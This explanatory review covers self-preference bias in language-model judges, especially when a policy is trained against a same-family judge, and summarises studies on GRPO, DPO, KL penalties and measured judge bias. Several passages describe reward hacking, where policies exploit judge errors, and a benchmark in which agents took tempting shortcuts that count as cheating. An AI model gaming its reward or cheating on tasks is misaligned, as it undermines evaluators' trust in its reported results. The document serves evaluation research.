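# Self-preference bias when a language model is trained against a judge from its own family

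## What does it mean to train a model against a judge from its own family?

Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency to score its own writing, or that of closely related models, higher than other graders or human readers would, or higher than it deserves. The bias matters for training because many developers now use one language model's scores to train another. If the scores favour writing familiar to the judge, the model being trained may learn to write that way instead of writing well.

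A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes those probabilities. The model being trained is the *policy*, and the *judge* is the language model whose scores serve as the policy's reward. A *model family* is one developer's line of models that share pretraining, data or descent, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. A same-family judge comes from the same line as the policy and can be the policy model itself.

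### One training step

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes the closest case as a baseline. The policy starts as Qwen3.5-9B, and the judge is a frozen copy of the same model, so only the policy's parameters change during training.

In each training step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt. The answers differ because the policy draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The judge reads each answer separately, and a "Yes" from the judge earns a reward of 1, while anything else earns 0. The judge's reward doesn't use an answer key. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy to make rewarded answers more probable. In other set-ups, the judge gives a mark out of ten, gives a verdict on each item of a written rubric, or picks the better of two answers.

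Developers turn such scores into a changed policy, or at least into changed output, in three main ways.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares the answers to one prompt with each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer's tokens. If the policy writes four answers and the judge accepts only the good one, the good answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If the judge also accepts a bad answer, both accepted answers get +1 and the other two get −1, so a single wrong verdict makes the update raise the bad answer's probability instead of lowering it. If the judge accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the policy learns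 nothing from the prompt. General leniency therefore has no effect under GRPO. A bias matters only when it separates one of the policy's answers from another, and since the policy wrote them all, self-preference would have to favor the answers that more closely resemble the judge's own writing.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train a model on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. The update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Either human labellers or a judge can choose the preferred answer. Standard DPO uses only which answer was preferred, so a judge's slight preference produces the same training pair as a strong one.

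In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers, the judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This shifts the output towards the judge's preferences without changing the policy's parameters.

### The KL penalty and reward hacking

Most training of this kind limits how far the policy moves from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. With a KL penalty, the optimiser maximises the reward minus a constant times the divergence; *DeepSeekMath* used a constant of 0.04. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for limiting the movement: a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. DPO builds the same trade-off into its loss. In best-of-n,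 where n is the number of answers, the divergence equals log n − (n−1)/n. This is about 0.64 nats for four answers and 3.17 for sixty-four, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, which is needed because the reward is only a stand-in for quality. A policy can gain reward in ways that do not make its answers better, which is called reward hacking or over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a policy against a smaller model, its score from the large model rose at first and later fell. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the large model's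 score at any given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Later work has extended the result without overturning it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Past a certain point, letting the policy move further improves performance only if the reward model has also learned from more data. None of this work isolates the effect of using a judge from the policy's own family. In the 2022 experiments, the policy and all the reward models came from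 OpenAI's GPT-3 line, so Gao and colleagues had no unrelated judge for comparison.

### Surprise and perplexity

Testing whether a judge rewards familiar text requires a measure of familiarity. One measure is surprise, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a given model assigns to each token in a text. For example, if the model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of surprise, here 2.83, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step.

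Surprise depends on the model scoring the text as well as on the text itself. The same four tokens could score 1.04 nats under a Qwen model and 1.6 under a Llama model. Comparisons across families rely on this, since if a policy drifts towards its judge in particular, its text should score lower under models from the judge's family but not under models from other families.

The KL penalty lowers the policy's reward for text to which the policy gives more probability than the reference model does. When the reference and the judge are the same frozen model, this penalty alone keeps the policy's text fairly probable under the judge, whatever the judge's scores reward. Low surprise under the judge at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of drift unless it can be compared with a measurement from the start.

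### Degrees of relatedness

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways two models can be related. They can be the same model. One can descend from the other, either because a developer trained the older model further or because the newer one learned from the older one's output. Or they can belong to the same family, with a similar architecture and overlapping pretraining data. Because a model can learn from the output of another company's model, a judge from a different company may still be related to the model being trained. Developers seldom disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

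Experiments suggest that a judge's closeness to the generator model affects its verdicts. Researchers trained small student models on text from a generator model and had judges compare the students. Their score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own generator's student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student.

| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
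| Same model | 23.6% |
| One descended from the other, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from one pairing, GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5, with Mistral-7B as the student. For GPT-4o against Llama 3.3, the same-model score was about zero, so using the same model as judge and data source does not guarantee a bias. Li and colleagues measured the relationship between a judge and the source of a student's training data. Training a policy on the judge's scores is a different case, so applying the trend in the table to it is an inference.

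### How AI feedback came to stay in the family

The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Human comparisons are slow and expensive. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with a model's. This feedback model read a conversation, two possible replies and one of sixteen written principles, and chose the reply that fitted the principle better. The reward model was trained on about 183,000 of these comparisons, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness. The feedback model and the policy both came from Anthropic's series of models. Over-trained policies became harsh or gave boilerplate replies, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues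 interpreted this as over-optimisation, but did not test whether the phrase appealed more to related models than to others.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) used PaLM 2 models for both the judge and the policy. When a large judge labelled the training data for a very small policy, human raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of its starting point, a model already fine-tuned on example summaries, 71% of the time. The figure was 73% with labels from people and 68% with a judge the same size as the policy. In another variant, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each. For helpful dialogue, the judge in this variant was the same checkpoint from which the policy started, and raters preferred the trained policy's responses 66% of the time.

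In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the same model is both policy and judge, so the judge changes during training. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times from 0 to 5. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answer with the highest average score over the one with the lowest, and the updated model wrote and scored the answers for the next round. Over three versions of the model, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve.

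Feedback from the same model can thus improve a policy as judged by graders outside the family, who were human in Google's case. Self-preference may reduce the gain, or distort style while quality rises, but it does not make the method useless.

By 2026, training a model against a judge from its own family was common. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a study of self-play on school mathematics, Zhou (2026) calls learning from a model's own evaluations "a central recipe". In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by GRPO on science questions, with Qwen3 models judging whether each answer met a list of weighted criteria. Training against an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.594. Training against a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose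 verdicts a simple classifier read from its internal activations, raised the score to 0.643. The larger judge needed 10.7 times as much computing time. Because the classifier was trained on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only the larger judge's verdicts came entirely from the Qwen3 family.

Cost explains much of the habit of using a judge from the policy's own family. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. Training also requires constant calls to the judge, which may have to score several long answers on several criteria at each step, and commercial providers charge for every call. Xie and colleagues point out that work with a proprietary judge is also hard to reproduce, because it depends on a fixed version that only the provider can keep available. An open model run on a laboratory's own machines avoids both problems. Song, Wu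 and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, paired a small Qwen3.5 policy with a much larger Qwen3.5 judge for dementia-care dialogue, and they report that Qwen3.5 carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A team that chooses a model family for its policy for these reasons has the same reasons to choose its judge from that family.

It is harder to tell how often the largest developers train a flagship model against a judge from its own family. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among systems trained with rubric-like criteria, and notes that DeepSeek-V4 has a generative reward model, one that writes out its judgements. It adds that companies often document these practices only in part.

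### Shared errors, family tastes and changes in the policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing human preference probabilities with a model's, and raises the question of how bias in the model's probabilities affects what the policy learns. The effect depends on the kind of bias.

Judges of every family share some errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", where a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer leaves out the required information. Zhou found wrong answers that Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted. A policy that exploits such errors is hacking its reward, even if the judge has no self-preference.

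A judge's family taste is what remains of its preferences after subtracting those it shares with other judges. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes it as the judge's win rate for its own family minus the average win rate that other judges give the same family. A preference that every judge shares, such as one for long answers, cancels out. Gemma and Llama judges favoured their smaller relatives by 3.80 and 2.63 percentage points, while the Qwen judge marked its relatives down by 2.78. These results are for judges reading finished text and don't show what a policy would learn from training against those judges.

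A change in the policy needs its own measurement, before and after training. *MetaRubric* describes how a shared error could cause such a change. Under GRPO, an empty answer that gets undeserved credit can match or beat a full one, and repeated updates can then reinforce generic statements. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports a case where a judge's preference did change the policy. With the data, starting policy and training settings held fixed, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge rewarded longer answers than a Qwen3-235B judge did, and more of the resulting policy's outputs hit the length limit. This doesn't show self-preference, because any judge might reward length. Showing self-preference would require a change that raises scores from the judge's own family but not from held-out judges, which come from other families and gave no reward in training.

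## Do judges favour their own family once quality is accounted for?

Much of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers disappears once quality is accounted for. The remainder is small on average, but it reaches ten or twenty percentage points for some judges and tasks. Raw win rates can't separate bias from quality. If a strong model picks its own answer over a weak model's nine times out of ten, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Researchers therefore compare the judge's verdicts with other evidence of quality, such as outside judges' verdicts, known answers, or how the same judge treats other models' mistakes.

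### Subtracting an outside verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had judges compare their own answers with another model's, then put the same pairs to three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The combined vote of these three is the gold judgment. The DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judgment gives them

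A positive DBG score means that the judge overrates its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its answers when compared with Llama-3.1-70B, scoring −2.2 points. It preferred its own answers on 52.3% of prompts, while the gold judgment favoured them on 54.5%. Comparing only the two models' judgments would have made Qwen look biased, because the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers on only 50.0% of prompts.

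The gold judgment also has errors. Human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models and preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, close to the gold judgment's 66%. But they agreed with the gold judgment on only 74% of individual pairs.

Small judges had far higher DBG scores than large ones. Against answers from Llama-3.1-70B, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points and the one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had no consistent advantage over an ordinary model of the same size and origin:

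| Judge | Gold win rate | Win rate it gives itself | DBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.2% | 62.8% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49.0% | 53.8% | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4% | 93.0% | 0.6 |

QwQ's score is low partly because it won so often. Chen, Wang and colleagues model the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality gap between the two answers, b is the judge's bias, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), or roughly σ′(δ) × b when the bias is small. The slope σ′ is largest when the answers are equally good, so a given bias moves a win rate of 49% about 3.6 times as far as one of 92%. If every prompt had the same quality gap, the three values of b would be about 0.11, 0.19 and 0.09, which would put QwQ close to the ordinary Qwen model.

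A judge can also get a high DBG score by being bad at judging. Suppose a very weak model wins 5% of comparisons according to the gold judgment. If that model judges by picking at random, it picks itself 50% of the time, and its DBG score is 45 points even though it has no preference for its own writing. The smallest Qwen model's 41.7 points could have arisen this way.

### Questions with known answers

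Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used a program to check answers instead of relying on gold judges. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

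Self-preference is justified when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is the correct one. It is harmful when the judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. On questions where exactly one of the two answers is correct, this gives two rates:

justified share = own correct answers picked ÷ all own answers picked

harmful rate = own wrong answers picked ÷ all own wrong answers

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a justified share of 97.3% and a harmful rate of 86.2%. Both can be high because the first is a share of the times the judge picked its own answer, while the second is a share of the questions it got wrong. For example, if a judge gets 95 of 100 questions right and picks its own answer on 94 of those and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong, its justified share is 94 out of 98, or 96%, and its harmful rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

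Better problem-solvers were generally better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. They also tended to have higher harmful rates, most clearly in mathematics and general knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of the seven opponents, and about half the time against the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. Strong models make few mistakes, so these percentages are based on few questions.

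In the main experiment, the judge gave its verdict in a single token. Chen, Wei and colleagues then let the same judges reason first, and also tried reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from similar Qwen and Llama models. The harmful rate on MATH500 fell in every case:

| Judge | No reasoning | Reasoning first | DeepSeek reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
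| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

The first two columns give the cleaner comparison because the judge and its answers stay the same. The reasoning versions write different answers and so fail on different questions. Reasoning helped less on MMLU, where it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate only from 48.1% to 41.2%.

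A high harmful rate doesn't prove that the judge favours its own work. A judge that got a problem wrong may reject the correct answer because it misunderstood the problem, and it might accept the same mistake from any other model.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this possibility. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with another model's, one that was also worse than the reference, and asked the judge again. For each question, the excess is:

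excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

If a judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance of winning and another model's wrong answer 55%, only five percentage points can count as self-preference, because the other 55 reflect the judge's difficulty with the question.

Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, and the rest was ordinary evaluator error. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some judges penalised their own mistakes more than other models' mistakes. On news summaries from the CNN/DailyMail collection, GPT-4's self-preference was 17.8 points below the baseline.

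The overall figure hides a strong pattern by size. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, using the answers and gold judgments that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released:

| Size of judge | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
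| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge does no better than chance. Larger judges choose inferior answers less often, but they favour their own inferior answers over other models' by a wider margin. At 32 billion parameters, this excess accounts for more than half of the cases in which the judge chooses its own inferior answer. This largely reconciles the two earlier studies. The DBG score falls with size because larger models judge better, even though their preference for their own answers grows.

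The same growth appears on questions with known answers, though less regularly. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20.0 points on MATH500 (from only 20 questions) and 19.3 on MMLU. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU but −3.8 on MATH500. The excess is smaller for judges of the size common in small training experiments. Across AlpacaEval and the three tasks with known answers, it ranged from 4.9 to 10.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −4.7 to 6.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

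The baseline depends on the replacement answers being about as bad as the judge's own. A strong model's mistakes may be more convincing than a weak model's, which would inflate the excess. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer, and again using only models of similar overall accuracy. Both checks gave consistent results, with more statistical noise. Another limitation for same-family judging is that replacements are matched to the judge's answer by outcome, so they can come from other models in the judge's family. When they do, subtracting the baseline also removes any preference for the family as a whole.

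Having judges reason before giving a verdict looks less dependable against this baseline. It reduced the excess for some judges, but the excess tended to rise for Qwen models and on MMLU overall. The large drops in the harmful rate may therefore come mainly from better judging.

During training, a policy gets undeserved reward whether the judge prefers its own family's answers or simply makes mistakes, so the distinction matters mostly for choosing a remedy. Using a judge from another family might remove that preference, but it would help with ordinary errors only where the new judge didn't make the same ones.

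### Grading against a rubric

Many training set-ups never show the judge two answers side by side. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that mark one answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Their main subjective test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people. Twelve models served as both writers and judges, and the majority vote of five large judges supplied the reference score. For each judge and writer, Pombal and colleagues computed:

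deviation = (judge's score − reference score) − judge's average difference over all twelve writers

The second term removes general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma-3-4B overrated itself by 10.90 points and its two larger relatives by 8.46 and 5.81. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.63 points but underrated its relative GPT-oss-120B by 1.52, so its preference didn't extend to that model.

The two larger Gemma judges overrated Gemma-3-4B by 3.05 and 4.40 points, but both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges also overrated it, by 3.2 to 4.9 points. A mistake shared by many judges would explain the larger Gemmas' scores just as well as family bias would, although it can't explain most of the 10.90 points by which Gemma-3-4B overrated itself.

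The Llama family showed no strong preference. Llama 4 Maverick's deviation for its own answers was −0.19 and Llama 4 Scout's was +2.62, but some unrelated judges overrated Scout by more than that. Maverick's figure is probably a little too low because Maverick, unlike Gemma-3-4B and GPT-5, was one of the five reference judges and so pulled the reference towards its own verdicts.

Pombal and colleagues also used criteria that a program can check. For these, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as using no commas, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, where judges had to decide whether a program would pass a given test, the ratio was 1.03 for Gemma-3-27B, 1.78 for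 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's ratio is striking partly because 97% of its verdicts were correct. A strong programmer's bugs may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the judges overall had misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 among the hardest programs, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias.

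### Students of a related model

A judge can also favour models that learned from its text. Li and colleagues measured this in their preference leakage experiments with a score averaged over two student models. Each student's score is (a − b) ÷ (a + b), where a is its win rate from the judge linked to it and b is its win rate from the other judge. The average was 23.6% when the judge had written a student's training data, and 2.8% when a more distant relative of the judge had written it. A student would score about 24% if, for example, its linked judge gave it 62% of the wins and the other judge gave it 38%, so these percentages are not comparable with DBG points.

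Each student was trained on a generator's answers to 30,000 prompts. The pattern held when Qwen2.5-14B replaced Mistral-7B as the student. The score was 27.9% for GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 and 21.9% for Llama 3.3 against Gemini 1.5, but only 1.7% for GPT-4o against Llama 3.3. The score compares two judges reading the same answers, so it controls for answer quality only if both judges recognise quality equally well.

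In another test, Li and colleagues used human verdicts as the measure of quality. They collected pairs of answers in which people had chosen a winner and one answer came from a student model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, trained on output from GPT-4 or a close relative. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs. It turned a larger share of the students' losses into wins than of their wins into losses, a gap of 17.8 percentage points. Random error would affect both shares about equally, so it can't easily produce this gap. But GPT-4 could have favoured some feature of the students' answers that unrelated judges also like, and the test can't rule this out because no unrelated judge read the same pairs. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced the gap only to 15.6 points.

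One variant comes close to training against a judge. Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on text written by people, then had GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 choose the better of two answers and used DPO to train a separate copy on each judge's choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students imitated the generators' answers directly. Training on a judge's choices thus made that judge favour the student somewhat more, although the result covers only one pair of judges and varied between benchmarks (7.7% and 2.7%). Mistral belongs to neither judge's family, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shared family would make the effect larger.

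### Estimates for whole families

Two recent benchmarks used judges from the same families as some of the models they tested. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to prompts that signal a risk to children. Three judges score each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (seriously harmful), and the response fails if the weighted average reaches 1.7. Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight, GPT-5.4 has 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 5%. A score of 2 from Opus is therefore enough to fail a response, even if the other two judges give it 1, while a response that Opus scores 1 normally fails only if GPT-5.4 gives it at least 4. If Opus were slightly lenient towards Claude models, that could change the verdict on a borderline response.

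Such leniency would probably not explain the large differences between models. Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of the prompts, while GPT-5.4, which was one of the judges, failed 58.0%. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also chose the weights to match human annotations, and the panel agreed with parents on held-out responses about as well as parents agreed with each other.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured their judges' leniency towards related models and found effects close to zero. Their agents worked on machine-learning tasks that contained a tempting shortcut, and two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each agent had cheated. The judges differed in strictness, so the analysis takes their disagreement on unrelated agents as a starting point and measures how it changes on related ones:

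| Agents | Claude judge finds cheating | GPT judge finds cheating | Gap | Change from unrelated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 48.6% | 53.3% | −4.7 | |
| Claude | 70.0% | 75.6% | −5.6 | −0.82 |
| GPT | 48.9% | 51.1% | −2.2 | +2.51 |

Every gap is the Claude rate minus the GPT rate, so both changes, despite their opposite signs, point towards slight leniency by a judge towards its own family. The 95% intervals run from −4.16 to +2.50 points for Claude and from −0.14 to +4.88 for GPT. Both include zero, the second only just, and neither rules out a leniency of about four points. The method also can't distinguish between GPT-5.4 being lenient towards its own family and Claude being harsh towards it. As a further check, Prasad and colleagues had an unrelated judge, GLM-5.2, review every run. It found cheating in 59.5% of them, against an average of 57.1% for the original two judges.

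### What could explain the spread

The studies differ in several ways, so any explanation of their results is partly inference. One likely factor is how easily the judge can check the criterion. The judges in BAITBENCH could see the agent's code and its score on hidden data, which left little to subjective judgement. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about following instructions. Preference leakage was likewise weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming. However, even an objective criterion can be hard to check. A judge that only reads a program's code can be wrong about whether it passes its tests, as GPT-5 was on LiveCodeBench.

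Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference on IFEval when judges compared two answers than when they marked one answer against a rubric. If that holds elsewhere, DPO with preference pairs labelled by a judge is more exposed to this bias than GRPO with a yes-or-no reward for each answer.

Strong judges accept fewer wrong answers than weak judges, which accept many from all models, but strong judges can favour their own family more. Reasoning doesn't reliably correct this bias. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval.

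A judge that prefers its own answers may not prefer those of other models in its family. GPT-5 favoured itself but not GPT-oss-120B, and preference leakage was smaller when the models were less closely related. The Qwen judge of story feedback even marked other Qwen models down. Results for judges scoring their own answers therefore apply best to a policy that starts as a copy of its judge, and less well to a smaller model from the same family.

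## Is the cause familiar wording, recognised authorship or shared mistakes?

Researchers have proposed three reasons why a judge might favour its own family's answers. The judge may prefer wording it finds easy to predict, it may recognise the text as its own, or it may accept a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake. The familiar wording explanation has the broadest support, though most of the evidence is correlational. Shared mistakes matter most on questions with a right answer. Recognition is the hardest to isolate, because altering a text to hide its author also makes the wording less familiar.

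### Familiar wording

A model usually finds its own text easy to predict. If judges reward predictable text, whoever wrote it, they will favour their own writing without having to recognise it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. Eight of the models that had written the answers served as judges.

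GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of those in which they preferred the other model's. Some of that gap may be noise. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the pairs it lost probably include many in which the two answers were close in quality.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given answer within each group. The human votes matter because predictable answers may also be better. Four judges (two Vicuna models, Koala and OpenAssistant's Pythia model) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Their preference was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, which points to familiarity rather than authorship.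 Dolly and StableLM did show a different pattern when judging their own answers, and StableLM had no clear preference for predictable text.

This test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities weren't available, so the cause of its bias wasn't measured. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced judge may reward answers that follow its own habits about how to respond, a broader kind of familiarity than word choice. They also tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which favoured predictable text more than people did, but the collection contained no answers from those models.

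*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested model families instead of single models. Judges from Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 compared answers from the same four families, though no judge scored its own answers. Each family's answers got more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges on average. The difference was 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. However, the Qwen judge of story feedback marked down other Qwen models, so whether a judge favours its own family seems to depend on the task or the version of the model.

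The judge's average surprisal was 0.69 nats per token on answers from its own family and 1.38 on answers from other families, corresponding to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Awuni and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of the family preference is associated with this difference. With quality, length and style held fixed, a shared family raised the log-odds of winning by 0.299, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 57%. When they added the judge's surprisal on the two answers to the regression, the estimate fell by 61% to 0.116, which would raise a 50% chance to 53%. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

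That 61% doesn't measure how much of the preference familiarity causes, because something else, such as shared training data, could make an answer both easier for the judge to predict and closer to its standards of quality. Awuni and colleagues also measured surprise on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the bias should disappear among texts that a judge finds equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues sorted the answers each judge had read into four groups by perplexity. In the most predictable group, judges wrongly passed their own failed LiveCodeBench programs 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models. Some self-preference in programming therefore remained among highly predictable texts, although a judge's own programs could still be the most predictable in that group. The ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval,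 where the interval included 1. Most estimates for the other groups were too imprecise to be useful.

Perplexity also explains little of a related bias, judges' preference for English answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer these answers simply because English is more familiar to them. The judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, often in different languages. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual evaluation, perplexity and preference had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more strongly when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

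Adding the answer's language to the regression improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Perplexity may matter more than it appears to here, because Zhou and colleagues had to measure it on answers that GPT-4.1 had rewritten to match the judge's style, and the rewriting adds noise.

### Recognised authorship

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. By recognition they mean only that a model can tell its outputs from other text, not that it has any concept of itself. Using news summaries written by people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, they asked a model in separate prompts which of two summaries it had written and which it preferred. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training.

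Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles from one of two collections, XSUM or CNN/DailyMail. They tested the models on other articles from both. As controls, they trained further copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5, where each score is the model's average confidence in its own summary and 0.5 means no preference:

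| Training | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN recognition | CNN preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognise own summary, on XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognise own summary, on CNN | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Pick the longer summary, on CNN | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Pick the one with more vowels, on CNN | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

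Self-preference rose with self-recognition, even on the collection the model hadn't trained on. The control models showed the same relationship, which Panickssery and colleagues take as a sign that recognition training did not create the link between the two.

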